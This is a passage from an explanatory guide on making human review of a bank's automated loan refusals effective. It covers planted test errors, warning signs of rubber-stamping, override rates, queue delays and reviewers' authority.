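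To detect reviewers who overturn too many refusals, the bank also needs to plant sound ones or have a second person check some of those overturned. It will eventually learn more from repayments, since an overturned refusal becomes a loan. If these borrowers repay about as well as others, the reviewers were probably right to overrule the software.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. If the bank punishes misses, reviewers have a reason to hunt for planted files, perhaps by looking for invented-sounding names, and to neglect the real ones. Prompt feedback could be more useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more hidden defects after they learned what they had missed.

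### Signs that review is failing

Ordinary records cover every file, not just the few tested each day with planted errors. In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added two measures that organisations can track: how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases, and they propose a measure of their own, whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

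| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take only a few seconds | The files are simple | See whether reviewers opened the original documents |
| Complicated files take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers prepare difficult files elsewhere | Ask them to explain a few decisions |
| Reviewers never overturn a refusal | The software is right | Plant errors |
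| Reviews get faster over the day | Simpler files arrive later | Put similar planted files early and late in the shift |
| Reviewers stop requesting documents for large loans | Applicants now send complete files | Count the missing documents |
| One reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others' | That person gets harder cases | Give the same files to two people |

The override rate is particularly easy to misread. IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, while the EDPS treats frequent intervention as a sign that the system is deficient, and both can be right. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, a figure as ambiguous as a high approval rate.

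Planting errors can help a bank learn whether reviewers rarely overturn refusals because the software is accurate or because they are careless. Suppose reviewers overturn none of 2,000 real refusals in a month. If they catch 90% of the planted errors, the software's true error rate is probably below 0.17%, or about three wrong refusals. If they catch only 10%, the rate is probably below 1.5%, or about 30 wrong refusals. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, but even a rough comparison is better than using the override rate alone.

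These measures can also do harm. If a bank requires reviewers to overturn 5% of refusals, they will overturn 5% whether or not those refusals are wrong. If it sets a minimum reviewing time, reviewers may leave files open on a screen without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to evaluate staff. The bank should decide in advance who may see the records and for what purpose.

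### Delay, blocked files and the reviewer's position

The extra checking makes some applicants wait longer. With two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files, the bank has 12 hours for 11.5 hours of work. If one is ill, the other can finish 60 files, and 55 applicants wait until at least the next day. A third reviewer would prevent most of these delays and reduce the temptation to clear a queue by reading less of each file.

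When nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA and AWS both advise blocking it by default. The bank would therefore hold the refusal letter and leave the application undecided. An insurer using the same design would have to keep paying for a patient's nursing care until someone had reviewed the proposal to end it. In each case, the organisation should choose the default by considering who the delay would harm.

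The gate will also stop some applications it shouldn't. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a gate blocked about 4% of the legitimate tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. At a similar rate, the bank's gate would wrongly stop 16 applications a day, adding 1.6 hours of work at six minutes each. The bank should record which rule stopped each application, because a rule that mostly blocks, for example, people who have recently changed their names needs fixing even if its overall error rate is low.

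Reviewers need to know enough about lending to disagree with the software. The EDPS recommends periodically testing their decisions without its help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the whole task unaided. Judging an application before seeing its score gives them some of that practice. But reviewers who mainly see proposed refusals may lose their sense of what an ordinary good application looks like, which is another reason to have them review proposed approvals too.

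Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. At the bank, a reviewer who can overturn one refusal but can't get step 3 changed will have to correct the same mistake for every freelance translator.

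Authority alone may not be enough to protect applicants. The EDPS describes experiments that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The bank therefore shouldn't pay reviewers according to how many files they finish or how often they agree with the software. It also has to tell them plainly that approving a sound loan to someone the software would have refused counts as good work.
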